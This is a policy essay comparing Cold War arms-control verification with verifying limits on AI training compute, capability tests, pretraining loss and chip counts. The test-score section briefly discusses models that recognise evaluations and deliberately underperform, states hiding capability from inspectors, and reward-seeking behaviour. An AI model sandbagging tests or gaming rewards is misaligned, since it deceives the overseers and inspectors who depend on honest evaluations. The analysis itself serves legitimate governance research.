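Sea-launched cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft, were a problem for the START I negotiators too. Nuclear and conventional versions of the American Tomahawk looked the same, and the US Navy refused to say which of its ships carried nuclear weapons. Checking a limit would have meant letting Soviet inspectors aboard. In July 1989, American and Soviet scientists tested one method on the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. They placed a radiation detector on a launch tube and identified the warhead inside from its gamma rays. This meant inspectors could recognise a nuclear missile without opening the tube, but they still had to be on the ship.

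The United States and the Soviet Union left long-range nuclear cruise missiles deployed at sea out of START I and made political declarations about them alongside it. Each would state every year how many it planned to deploy, up to a maximum of 880, with no provision for checking the numbers. The ceiling hardly mattered, because within months both sides had promised to take these missiles off their ships. *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, a paper by Corin from a US research centre on nonproliferation, cites an estimate that the United States still had about 320 of them in 2001. In 2010, the United States announced their retirement.

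In the 1990s, states cut back their nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles, which they had left out of START I. The declarations covering these missiles lapsed with the treaty in 2009, and the weapon has since returned. The nuclear version of Russia's Kalibr, a cruise missile with a range of 2,500 kilometres, has probably replaced an older Soviet type on some attack submarines, according to Kristensen and colleagues. The United States decided in 2018 to develop a new nuclear cruise missile for its navy. Neither programme is now subject to a ceiling, even an unverified one.

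### The pledges of 1991 and 1992

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for use on a battlefield or within one region. They have included artillery shells, mines, depth charges, short-range missiles and bombs for fighter aircraft. Official documents now usually call them nonstrategic. Range and explosive power don't always distinguish them from strategic weapons, so the Congressional Research Service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons* (2021) mostly defines them as any nuclear weapons that the treaties on strategic arms did not cover.

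In 1991 the Soviet Union kept these weapons at hundreds of sites, some in republics that were about to become independent. After a failed coup in Moscow that August, American officials were unsure who controlled the arsenal. They worried most about tactical weapons, which seemed the easiest to steal. President George H. W. Bush asked his advisers for new proposals in early September and announced the result three weeks later. To avoid long negotiations, he made his own pledges and invited Moscow to match them. Mikhail Gorbachev did so eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin added further Russian pledges in January 1992. The American and Russian pledges are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

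| | United States | Soviet Union, then Russia |
|---|---|---|
| **Ground forces** | Destroy all artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and mines |
| **Ships and attack submarines** | Withdraw all tactical weapons; destroy some and store the rest | Withdraw all tactical weapons; destroy a third |
| **Air defence** | No pledge | Move warheads into storage; destroy half |
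| **Aircraft** | Withdraw weapons for naval aircraft; keep air force bombs | Destroy half of the air force's weapons |

The pledges had no legal force, and neither side had to exchange data or admit inspectors. Even so, according to Corin, the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 weapons, which he calls the deepest reductions in nuclear arsenals up to that time. He cites estimates by the researcher Joshua Handler that American tactical weapons fell from 7,165 in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001, a cut of 77 per cent, and that the Soviet stockpile fell from between 15,000 and 21,700 to a Russian one of about 3,590, a cut of 76 to 83 per cent.

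These numbers are evidence against the idea that states always build up what they leave unchecked. But it is unclear how much the pledges achieved. The United States had already scrapped several types of tactical weapon, and a study by its own military staff had found nuclear artillery troublesome, expensive and largely obsolete. Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament quoted by Corin, said in 1999 that Russia would have dismantled the weapons it gave up even without the pledges. The Soviet army had begun to bring its tactical weapons home before either president made his pledge. The pledges probably sped up cuts that both militaries could accept, and gave Gorbachev a reason to make them while he still could.

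### Doubts about Russian compliance

The United States withdrew its weapons by the middle of 1992 and in 2003 finished destroying those it had promised to eliminate. Russia's progress is much harder to follow. Its foreign minister said in 2000 that the work was almost done. In 2002 Russian officials said it would take until the end of 2004, if they had the money. In 2007 a Russian general reported that the army had given up all its tactical weapons and that the other services had made cuts of 30 to 60 per cent. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russian officials had claimed to be eliminating 2,000 warheads a year, a rate that many experts thought was beyond Russia's means.

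There was no agreed baseline for judging such statements. Handler's range for the Soviet stockpile in 1991 spans 6,700 warheads, more than three times the number of tactical warheads Russia is thought to have today. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* (2017) gives an even wider range, starting at 12,000. The American figures are not entirely consistent either. The United States said it would eliminate 850 warheads for its Lance missile, but documents released later recorded that it had dismantled 1,170.

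In 2005 the US State Department complained that Russia had not said what had happened to its nuclear artillery, mines or several other types of weapon. The department's 2017 compliance report did not repeat the complaint. In February 2026 DiNanno said that Russia had disregarded its commitments, failed to remove or destroy its weapons, and expanded its forces since 1992.

This can't be literally true. The US military now estimates that Russia has "up to 2,000" tactical warheads, so even if the Soviet Union had only 12,000 in 1991, Russia has since got rid of about 10,000. A more plausible complaint is that Russia did not fully keep its promise to destroy every warhead for its army's short-range missiles and artillery. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2021 estimate that the army still had about 70. That estimate could be wrong, and outsiders can't check it without inspections or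 data.

### Left out of New START

No treaty followed the pledges. In 1997 the two presidents agreed to discuss tactical weapons as part of a third START treaty, but those talks ended in 2000 without result. A treaty signed in 2002 covered only strategic warheads. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with inspections and regular exchanges of data. It did not limit tactical weapons. DiNanno says the American negotiators knew about the problem but couldn't get an agreement on it.

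When the US Senate approved New START in December 2010, it called for talks with Russia within a year to "secure and reduce tactical nuclear weapons in a verifiable manner". The United States raised the subject by that deadline, but Russia refused to begin talks until the United States removed its own tactical bombs from Europe. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) records that the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all failed to negotiate verifiable limits on these weapons.

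The United States and Russia came closest to limiting tactical warheads in 2020, when they discussed freezing all their nuclear warheads for a year in return for a one-year extension of New START. American officials said Russia had never before agreed to include tactical warheads in arms control talks. But the United States insisted on monitoring, Russia rejected it, and the freeze was never agreed.

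Tactical nuclear weapons would have been difficult to monitor. Inspectors under New START could count strategic missiles and look at the warheads mounted on them. Most Russian launchers for tactical weapons can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and Russia is thought to keep the nuclear ones in central storage, so inspectors would have to go inside the storage sites to count them. Russia also has a military reason to refuse limits, because it regards tactical weapons as compensation for the stronger conventional forces of the United States and NATO. The 2020 talks suggest that monitoring was a separate obstacle, since Russia accepted a freeze on numbers and refused only the checks. But Russia would have given up very little under an unverified freeze, so accepting one isn't strong evidence that it would have complied.

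### Counting them today

Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia had about 1,794 tactical warheads in March 2026, but say they have little confidence in the figure. They assign about 767 to the navy, 488 to the air force, and the rest to the army and to air, missile and coastal defence. The United States has a few hundred.

The same group's estimate the previous year was 1,477. The increase of 317 came largely from a change in method. In March 2026 the US military published its own estimate of the total Russian arsenal for the first time in more than three decades. Kristensen and colleagues revised their figure to fit, so it does not independently confirm the American one. They warn that public estimates often rely on one another, and that many trace back to the US military, which tends to prefer high figures.

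In 2020 the US military predicted that Russia's nuclear stockpile would grow significantly within ten years, mainly because of tactical weapons. By 2026 this had not happened. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026) quotes a State Department report that found no signs of a large increase in tactical warheads. Russia has instead spent money on new ways to deliver them, including the Kalibr and the Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile. It also says it has stationed some tactical warheads in Belarus. If Russia has used these weapons to get around arms limits, it has done so by improving them and changing their military role, which a count of warheads can't measure.

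### The end of New START

New START's checks stopped working before its limits expired. In early 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped exchanging data, and the United States responded in kind. Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Since then the United States has relied on national technical means. The State Department concluded that Russia probably exceeded the warhead limit towards the end of 2025, but had "high confidence" that it had not done so by a large amount. Without inspectors, American intelligence could apparently rule out a large violation but was less sure about a small one.

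In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, as Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump said he wanted a new, better one. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

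Negotiators had left tactical weapons out of New START in order to reach an agreement, and 16 years later the treaty's opponents used the omission to argue against it. DiNanno complained that the treaty covered almost all of America's deployed nuclear weapons but only a fraction of Russia's stockpile, and he called this an "intolerable disadvantage". He also gave other reasons, chiefly that China's growing arsenal was under no limits. The treaty could not legally have been extended again in any case.

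New START also left out strategic warheads in storage. Russia has about 810 of these, according to Kristensen and colleagues, and could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 per cent if it put warheads back on its missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States could double the number of warheads on its land-based missiles, from 400 to 800. Loading bombers would take days or weeks, submarines months, and some land-based missiles years. The treaty limited the total number of launchers to make a rapid build-up harder.

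American officials met Russian and Chinese delegations in Geneva later in February, according to AFP's *US meeting Russia, China teams in Geneva on nuclear issue* (2026). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised in a joint statement to discuss reducing nuclear risks. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* noted that the statement set no timetable and did not mention a treaty to cut arsenals. As of 5 December 2026, no agreement limits the number of American or Russian nuclear weapons of any kind.

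### A ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but provides for no inspections. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action. Soviet negotiators would not accept inspectors, and a ban was hard to verify anyway because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought they had little military use, so it saw less need to insist on inspections.

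The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then enlarged its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. The programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and some independent scientists believed the Soviet explanation for years.

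The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. That year Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits soon broke down over access to military laboratories. Russia has never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors. Separate talks on adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed in 2001.

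The Soviet biological weapons programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention rather than exploiting a gap in it, because the convention banned everything the programme was doing. The lack of inspections made cheating much safer, though it was not why the Soviet Union wanted these weapons. The Soviet Union hid the very large programme for more than 15 years, even though a leak from one of its plants killed dozens of people in a major city.

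### Escape, stalling or neither

| What was left out | Escape? | Stalling? |
|---|---|---|
| **Underground tests, 1963** | Yes, and planned in advance | Yes: 33 years to a full ban, which is still not in force |
| **Warheads on each missile, 1972** | Yes, the clearest case | Yes: 19 years |
| **Intermediate-range missiles, 1972** | In part | For 15 years, until the INF Treaty |
| **Cruise missiles at sea, 1991** | No, though the weapon later returned | Yes, with no limit today |
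| **Tactical weapons, 1991–2010** | Not in numbers | Yes, with no treaty after 35 years |
| **Checks on biological weapons, 1972** | No: a secret violation | Yes, with no inspections after 54 years |

Stalling is therefore more common than escape. The omitted weapons that multiplied differ from those that declined mainly in whether armed forces wanted them. In 1972 the American and Soviet militaries both wanted more warheads, and SALT I had just closed off the other way to expand their missile forces, which was to build more launchers. By 1991 both militaries found nuclear artillery shells a burden and were glad to get rid of them. Military demand predicts the change in numbers better than verification does.

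Verification had more effect on what each side could know and how long the restraint lasted than on how many weapons were removed. Under the INF Treaty, both governments could confirm the destruction of a known number of missiles. The unverified 1991 pledges removed several times as many weapons, but the two sides were still arguing 35 years later about whether Russia had kept its word. These cases are few, and most involve the same two rivals, so they can't show how often to expect each outcome.

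Governments and companies want much more AI, so demand for it is closer to demand for warheads in 1972 than to demand for artillery shells in 1991. Parallel pledges like those of Bush and Gorbachev would probably work only for AI systems that their owners were already willing to give up. Limiting whatever is easiest to count also carries a risk. Under SALT I, the United States kept to its limit on launchers but still multiplied the number of targets it could hit. A state could likewise keep to a limit on chips while getting more capability from each one.

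## Turning a capability limit into something that can be measured

The drafters of an AI agreement face a choice like the one in SALT I. Governments worry about capability, but a rival's capability is hard to measure, and every easier measure leaves out part of the danger.

| What the agreement limits | What inspectors must see | What the limit misses | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
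| **Scores on capability tests** | The model, running with its best tools, and proof that it is the one in use | Secret models, and abilities that the tests don't cover or the model's owner hides | Models reach top marks within months or years |
| **Computation used in training** | What each large group of chips computed, and for how long | Better data and methods | The same FLOP produce a more capable model each year |
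| **Chips held** | The chips, or records of who made and bought them | What the chips do | Chips get faster, and each one yields more capability |
| **Permitted uses** | Code, data and outputs inside working data centres | Copies of the model running elsewhere | Developers find uses that the text doesn't mention |

### Test scores

Any single test covers a narrow range of ability, and most become too easy soon after they appear. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that

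score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, and an agreement could in principle ban any model above a set mark on such an index.

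A single score hides differences in what models do well. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166 points, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable led on software engineering alone by 167 to 164. A cap meant to restrain automated programming would therefore have stopped Fable first if it used the software engineering score, but Astra first if it used the overall index.

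An index may work better as an alarm than as a limit. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. But it raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of the simulated cases with no acceleration, so a government would want other evidence before accusing anyone.

Developers normally want their models to score well, but under a capability cap the inspected state wants a low score. State A could, for example, give State B's inspectors an older model, or a copy that A's engineers had retrained to forget certain skills, while its armed forces ran the original. To rule this out, B would have to check that the tested weights match the weights running in A's data centres, including centres B has never seen.

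A high score can prove a violation, but a low one doesn't prove compliance, because even an honest copy may score below its real ability. Ho and colleagues note that results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, the amount of inference compute and the scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps). Inspectors with a few days in a rival's building are unlikely to get as much out of a model as engineers who have worked with it for months.

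Models may also notice that they are being tested. Researchers at METR, a US organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, and 36 capability tests. They reported in November 2026 that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a test environment looked fake. A model that recognises a treaty test could do badly on purpose, and a state could train it to do so, though METR's finding doesn't show that any model has hidden a capability from an inspector.

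### Caps on training computation

Training computation is easier to check when a party is unwilling to cooperate, because it depends on chips and time rather than on how a model answers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international controls on AI. Four of them, all published in 2025, set numerical caps. The lowest cap is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The other three are *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

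At the speed assumed earlier for an H100 (40 per cent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second), 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | 100,000 H100s reach the ban in | 10,000 H100s reach the ban in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scher and colleagues** | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 7 hours | 3 days |
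| **Al Ramiah and colleagues** | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | 3 days | 29 days |
| **Miotti and colleagues** | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 289 days | 8 years |
| **Aguirre** | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 289 days | 8 years |

A large data centre could break the lowest cap overnight and resume serving customers in the morning, so a verifier would need an almost continuous record of what the chips were doing to rule that out. A cap that takes 289 days to break is much harder to violate secretly, but it permits most of what companies now do. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many with far less. Some were among the most capable models in the world when they came out, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would have permitted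 every model trained with less than 10²⁶, with at least a factor of ten to spare.

Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because they thought setting the cap too high would be much worse than setting it too low. Developers had already trained models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP when the draft appeared. The draft estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. States could keep using such models but could not train new ones on that scale.

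The same draft would require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would take about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP, and about five years to reach the banned level. This rule would stop a state from keeping useful numbers of chips outside the system, but sites that small are extremely hard to find.

Two of the proposals also limit processing speed. *A Narrow Path* would ban any data centre faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, which is the top speed of about 10,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of that speed, a single site would need almost eight years to reach the proposal's cap on training, so in practice the speed limit would restrict training more than the cap would. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher and would allow the 289-day run.

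Any cap also needs counting rules. An H100 can do roughly twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an agreement has to specify how to count each format. It also has to stop a developer from splitting a long run into two shorter ones and reporting them as different models.

### How better training methods erode a cap

The computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls every year because developers find better algorithms and better data. If it falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that requires 100 times the cap when an agreement begins will be achievable within the cap after log 100 ÷ log g years. A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP might therefore keep a state from matching a 10²⁶ FLOP model for only a few years.

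The value of g is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated it by assuming that capability follows

C = k log F + b

where F is training computation and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They took k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation share a training method and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. But Llama 2 by itself implied a factor of four and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20.

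In February 2026 Anson Ho made a broader estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, including the training that follows a model's initial training. His best guess was a factor of ten, though he warned that the evidence was poor, because companies seldom disclose how much computation they use and some developers tune their models to do well on tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a lower range from a 2024 study. The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracked the model that reached each level of capability with the least computation. That is close to what a treaty's drafters need to predict, which is when an existing capability will become possible under the cap.

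| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Time until a 10²⁶ capability fits under a 10²⁴ cap |
|---|---|---|
| ***International AI Safety Report 2026*** | 2 to 6 times | 2.6 to 6.6 years |
| **Ho and colleagues** | About 6 times (range 1 to 50) | 2.6 years (1.2 years to never) |
| **Epoch AI** | About 10 times (range 2 to 50) | 2 years (1.2 to 6.6 years) |
| **MIRI** | 16 to 60 times | 1.1 to 1.7 years |

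All of these estimates predate the faster progress of 2026. METR spent eleven weeks studying confidential research and unreleased models at Anthropic, and found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser*, METR was convinced that the extra speed did not come from training compute growing faster. If so, a limit on compute growth would not have prevented it.

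A low cap might erode more slowly than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the most important improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20, while an earlier study estimated an overall factor of 22,000. A ban on large runs would therefore deny developers some of the benefit of new methods. But the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the lowest proposed threshold for a ban, and they did not measure the gains from better data, which Ho thinks account for much of the progress.

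As training methods improve, a fixed cap on training compute allows more capability every year. An agreement could lower its cap each year to compensate. Scher and colleagues would let the parties to their agreement revise its cap, and would also restrict research into better training methods. But as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, a lower cap is harder to enforce because more people have enough chips to break it. Suppose a cap starts at 10²⁵ FLOP and has to fall by a factor of six each year. At the start, a violator needs about 10,000 H100s to break it in a month. Two years later, about 280 are enough, so inspectors have to find much smaller sites.

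### Limiting how well a model predicts text

OpenAI has proposed a measure that takes better training methods into account. A language model first learns to predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. This stage is called pretraining. Developers then test the model on text it has not seen and calculate

loss = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

where N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. This quantity is called pretraining loss or log-perplexity, and a lower value means better predictions.

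In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures for two models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On a collection of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and a recent model that began producing major results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. In natural logarithms, this means the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 to 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed that developers agree on a common limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross it until they have reached a stated milestone in monitoring AI.

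Better data and algorithms lower the loss, so they can't erode a limit on loss the way they erode a limit on FLOP, but they do bring developers to the limit sooner. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. These rates don't isolate training efficiency, because loss also falls when a developer uses more computation. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a smaller extent to AI automating the work.

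Rival states would find it difficult to use loss as a measure of capability. Scores depend on the test text and on how a developer divides text into tokens. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 model with OpenAI's because it had access to OpenAI's test text and used the same tokens, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The United States and China would have to agree on a text that neither had trained on. A state trying to stay under the limit would also want its model to predict badly, and could easily arrange this by submitting a version saved halfway through training.

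### Gains after pretraining

A limit on pretraining loss also doesn't cover anything done to a model after pretraining. Developers now put much of their effort into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. This can greatly improve a model's abilities without changing the pretrained model's loss.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had a loss of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Banning models with a loss below 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

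Ivanov tried to estimate the size of this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. With pretraining loss held equal, reasoning models with public weights still improved over time, at 52 per cent of the speed of the best public models. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. It might slow progress by less, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money into reinforcement learning. Kaplan also worries about this shift, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to seek a high score rather than do what its developer wanted.

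Drafters can write a cap on FLOP to include later training. The draft by Scher and colleagues has a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP for training that modifies an existing model. But even when every stage is counted, total computation has no fixed relationship to capability. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5 because it did more of this later training on a smaller model. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it better tools or more time to work on each problem, and neither adds to its training total.

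Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, creates another gap. The small model acquires many of the teacher's abilities with much less computation. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training computation. DistilBERT is tiny by current standards, and the saving may differ for the most capable models. But if a treaty lets states keep the strong models they already have, states can use them to train new ones that stay under the cap. To prevent this, drafters could count the computation that went into the teacher. A verifier would then need to know where the training data came from, but producing that data looks like ordinary inference.

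### Chips and permitted uses

A limit on chips avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on how a developer trains. It also restricts how many copies of a model a state can run at once, which a training cap does not, since a small team of AI agents and a team of a million may use the same model. But a chip limit doesn't cap the total compute used for training, because a permitted stock of chips can go on training for years. Like a FLOP cap, it also becomes less effective as training methods improve, and counting chips in H100-equivalents corrects only for faster hardware.

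Rules on permitted uses can target the danger more precisely. A treaty could let data centres run existing models but not train new ones. The monitoring that Scher and colleagues propose starts by telling these two activities apart. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because much of it consists of running the model to produce attempts at a task. Inspectors who saw only how busy the chips were might mistake it for serving customers. To be certain, they might need to examine the code and data, which companies and armies most want to protect.

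Since every measure fails in a different way, a workable agreement would probably combine several. It could limit chips to restrict what a state can do in total, cap the FLOP used in each training run, and test declared models to find any that are more capable than expected. Kaplan recommends a combination for companies too, including capability tests after all training is finished, outside auditors working inside the company, and a delay before a developer uses a new model to help build the next one. These ideas would be harder to apply between states, because a foreign inspector is likely to see much less than an auditor inside a company can.

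### The Threshold Test Ban

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons from the end of March 1976. A kiloton is the explosive energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15. The treaty was meant to make new high-yield warheads harder to develop, and it used a cap on test size as a proxy for limiting that development. Neither side could measure the other's tests directly, so each had to infer their size from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away.

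Seismologists convert the magnitude of a tremor, m, into an explosive yield, Y, with a formula of the type

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

The values of a and b depend on the rock. The main American test site, in Nevada, lies above hot rock that weakens seismic waves, while the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits them well. Later studies put a and b at about 3.92 and 0.81 for Nevada, and 4.45 and 0.75 for Semipalatinsk. A 150-kiloton explosion would therefore have a magnitude of about 5.68 in Nevada and 6.08 at Semipalatinsk. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Soviet explosion would estimate it at about 470 kilotons, three times the limit.

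American analysts corrected for the difference in geology but disagreed about how large the correction should be. From 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were likely violations. Seismologists outside the government, including Lynn Sykes of Columbia University, replied that the correction was too small and that the Soviet Union appeared to be keeping to the limit. The CIA changed its method in 1986 and lowered its estimates.

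The treaty partly addressed this problem by requiring each side to give the other geological data about its test sites and the yields of some past explosions, which would have let both correct their formulas. But this exchange was due only after ratification, and the United States would not ratify without better verification. So the dispute continued partly because neither side had this data.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to measure one explosion at each other's test site, in the Joint Verification Experiment. The first was in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread through the rock, and scientists calculated the yield from how fast the cable shortened. They could then compare this yield with the seismic waves from the same explosion.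 The Soviet test supported those who had argued for a larger correction.

A new protocol, signed in June 1990, turned these methods into rules. For any test planned above 50 kilotons, the other side could measure the explosion from close by and use seismic stations inside the testing country. Above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors to examine the rock. The treaty entered into force that December, more than 16 years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it. The Soviet Union had held its last test in October, so American inspectors never measured a Soviet explosion under the new rules.

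An AI agreement could lead to the same kind of false accusation. Suppose A has better training methods than B and produces an unusually capable model within the cap on computation. B, judging by its own methods, might conclude that A had far exceeded the cap. To show otherwise, A might have to explain how it trained the model and so give up its advantage, whereas the Soviet Union could reveal what kind of rock lay under Semipalatinsk without revealing how to build a bomb.

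The comparison with limits on nuclear tests fails in other ways too. A large underground explosion produces seismic waves that other countries can detect without the testing state's cooperation, so American analysts usually knew when and where a large Soviet test had taken place and argued only about its size. A training run produces no such signal, and a state can pause it, move it or spread it over many months. The rock under the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk also stayed the same, so one careful measurement there could improve the estimates for both earlier and later tests. If the United States and China trained a model together to learn how much capability a given number of FLOP produces, the result could be out of date within a year.

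## Counting AI chips without relying on declarations

A limit on chips needs a starting count. If State A declares two million H100-equivalents, State B has to judge whether the real number is closer to three million. B can make its own estimate because most of the world's AI chips come from a few companies that know what they made and who bought it. B can compare this estimate with A's declaration and with what inspectors find at A's declared sites.

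### From the factory to the data centre

An AI chip consists of a processor and several stacks of very fast memory, joined in one package. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that very few firms can carry out each step: making the processor, making the memory, and joining them.

| Step | Who controls it | What a verifier could count |
|---|---|---|
| **Making the machines that print the finest circuits** | ASML, in the Netherlands, has no competitor | Machines delivered, and to which factories |
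| **Making the processor** | TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced ones | Silicon wafers processed |
| **Making the memory** | SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, and Micron, in the United States | Memory stacks sold to each chip company |
| **Packaging** | TSMC has no rival on a similar scale | Finished packages |

Each step produces a separate count, and the counts should be consistent with each other. Suppose each chip needs eight memory stacks, and memory makers sold 40 million stacks for AI chips in a year, enough for five million chips. If chip companies report selling 4.5 million, the verifier has to find out whether the other four million stacks were faulty, are still in a warehouse, or went into half a million unreported chips. To hide those chips, a state would have to get several companies in different countries to falsify their records in matching ways.

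Koopmanschap and Barten think three measures would be technically enough to control new chips: tracking each one from the factory to a monitored site, refusing transfers anywhere else, and halting production at any plant inspectors can't track. They consider a secret factory for the most advanced chips infeasible for now. But they don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. All the companies in the table are in the United States or in places that work closely with it on export controls, so China would probably want its own inspectors in the factories before it trusted the count.

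No treaty gives a verifier these records today, so researchers estimate chip numbers from financial data. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's output from its revenue and the prices of its chips (Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales). To work out who owns the chips, it starts from Nvidia's disclosure that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data centre revenue. It then divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, and checks the result against what each company spends on equipment and buildings (Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip owners).

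Sales figures also exceed the number of chips in operation. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not start running for months. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but that only about 16 million were in operation. A state could claim that its hidden chips were still on the way.

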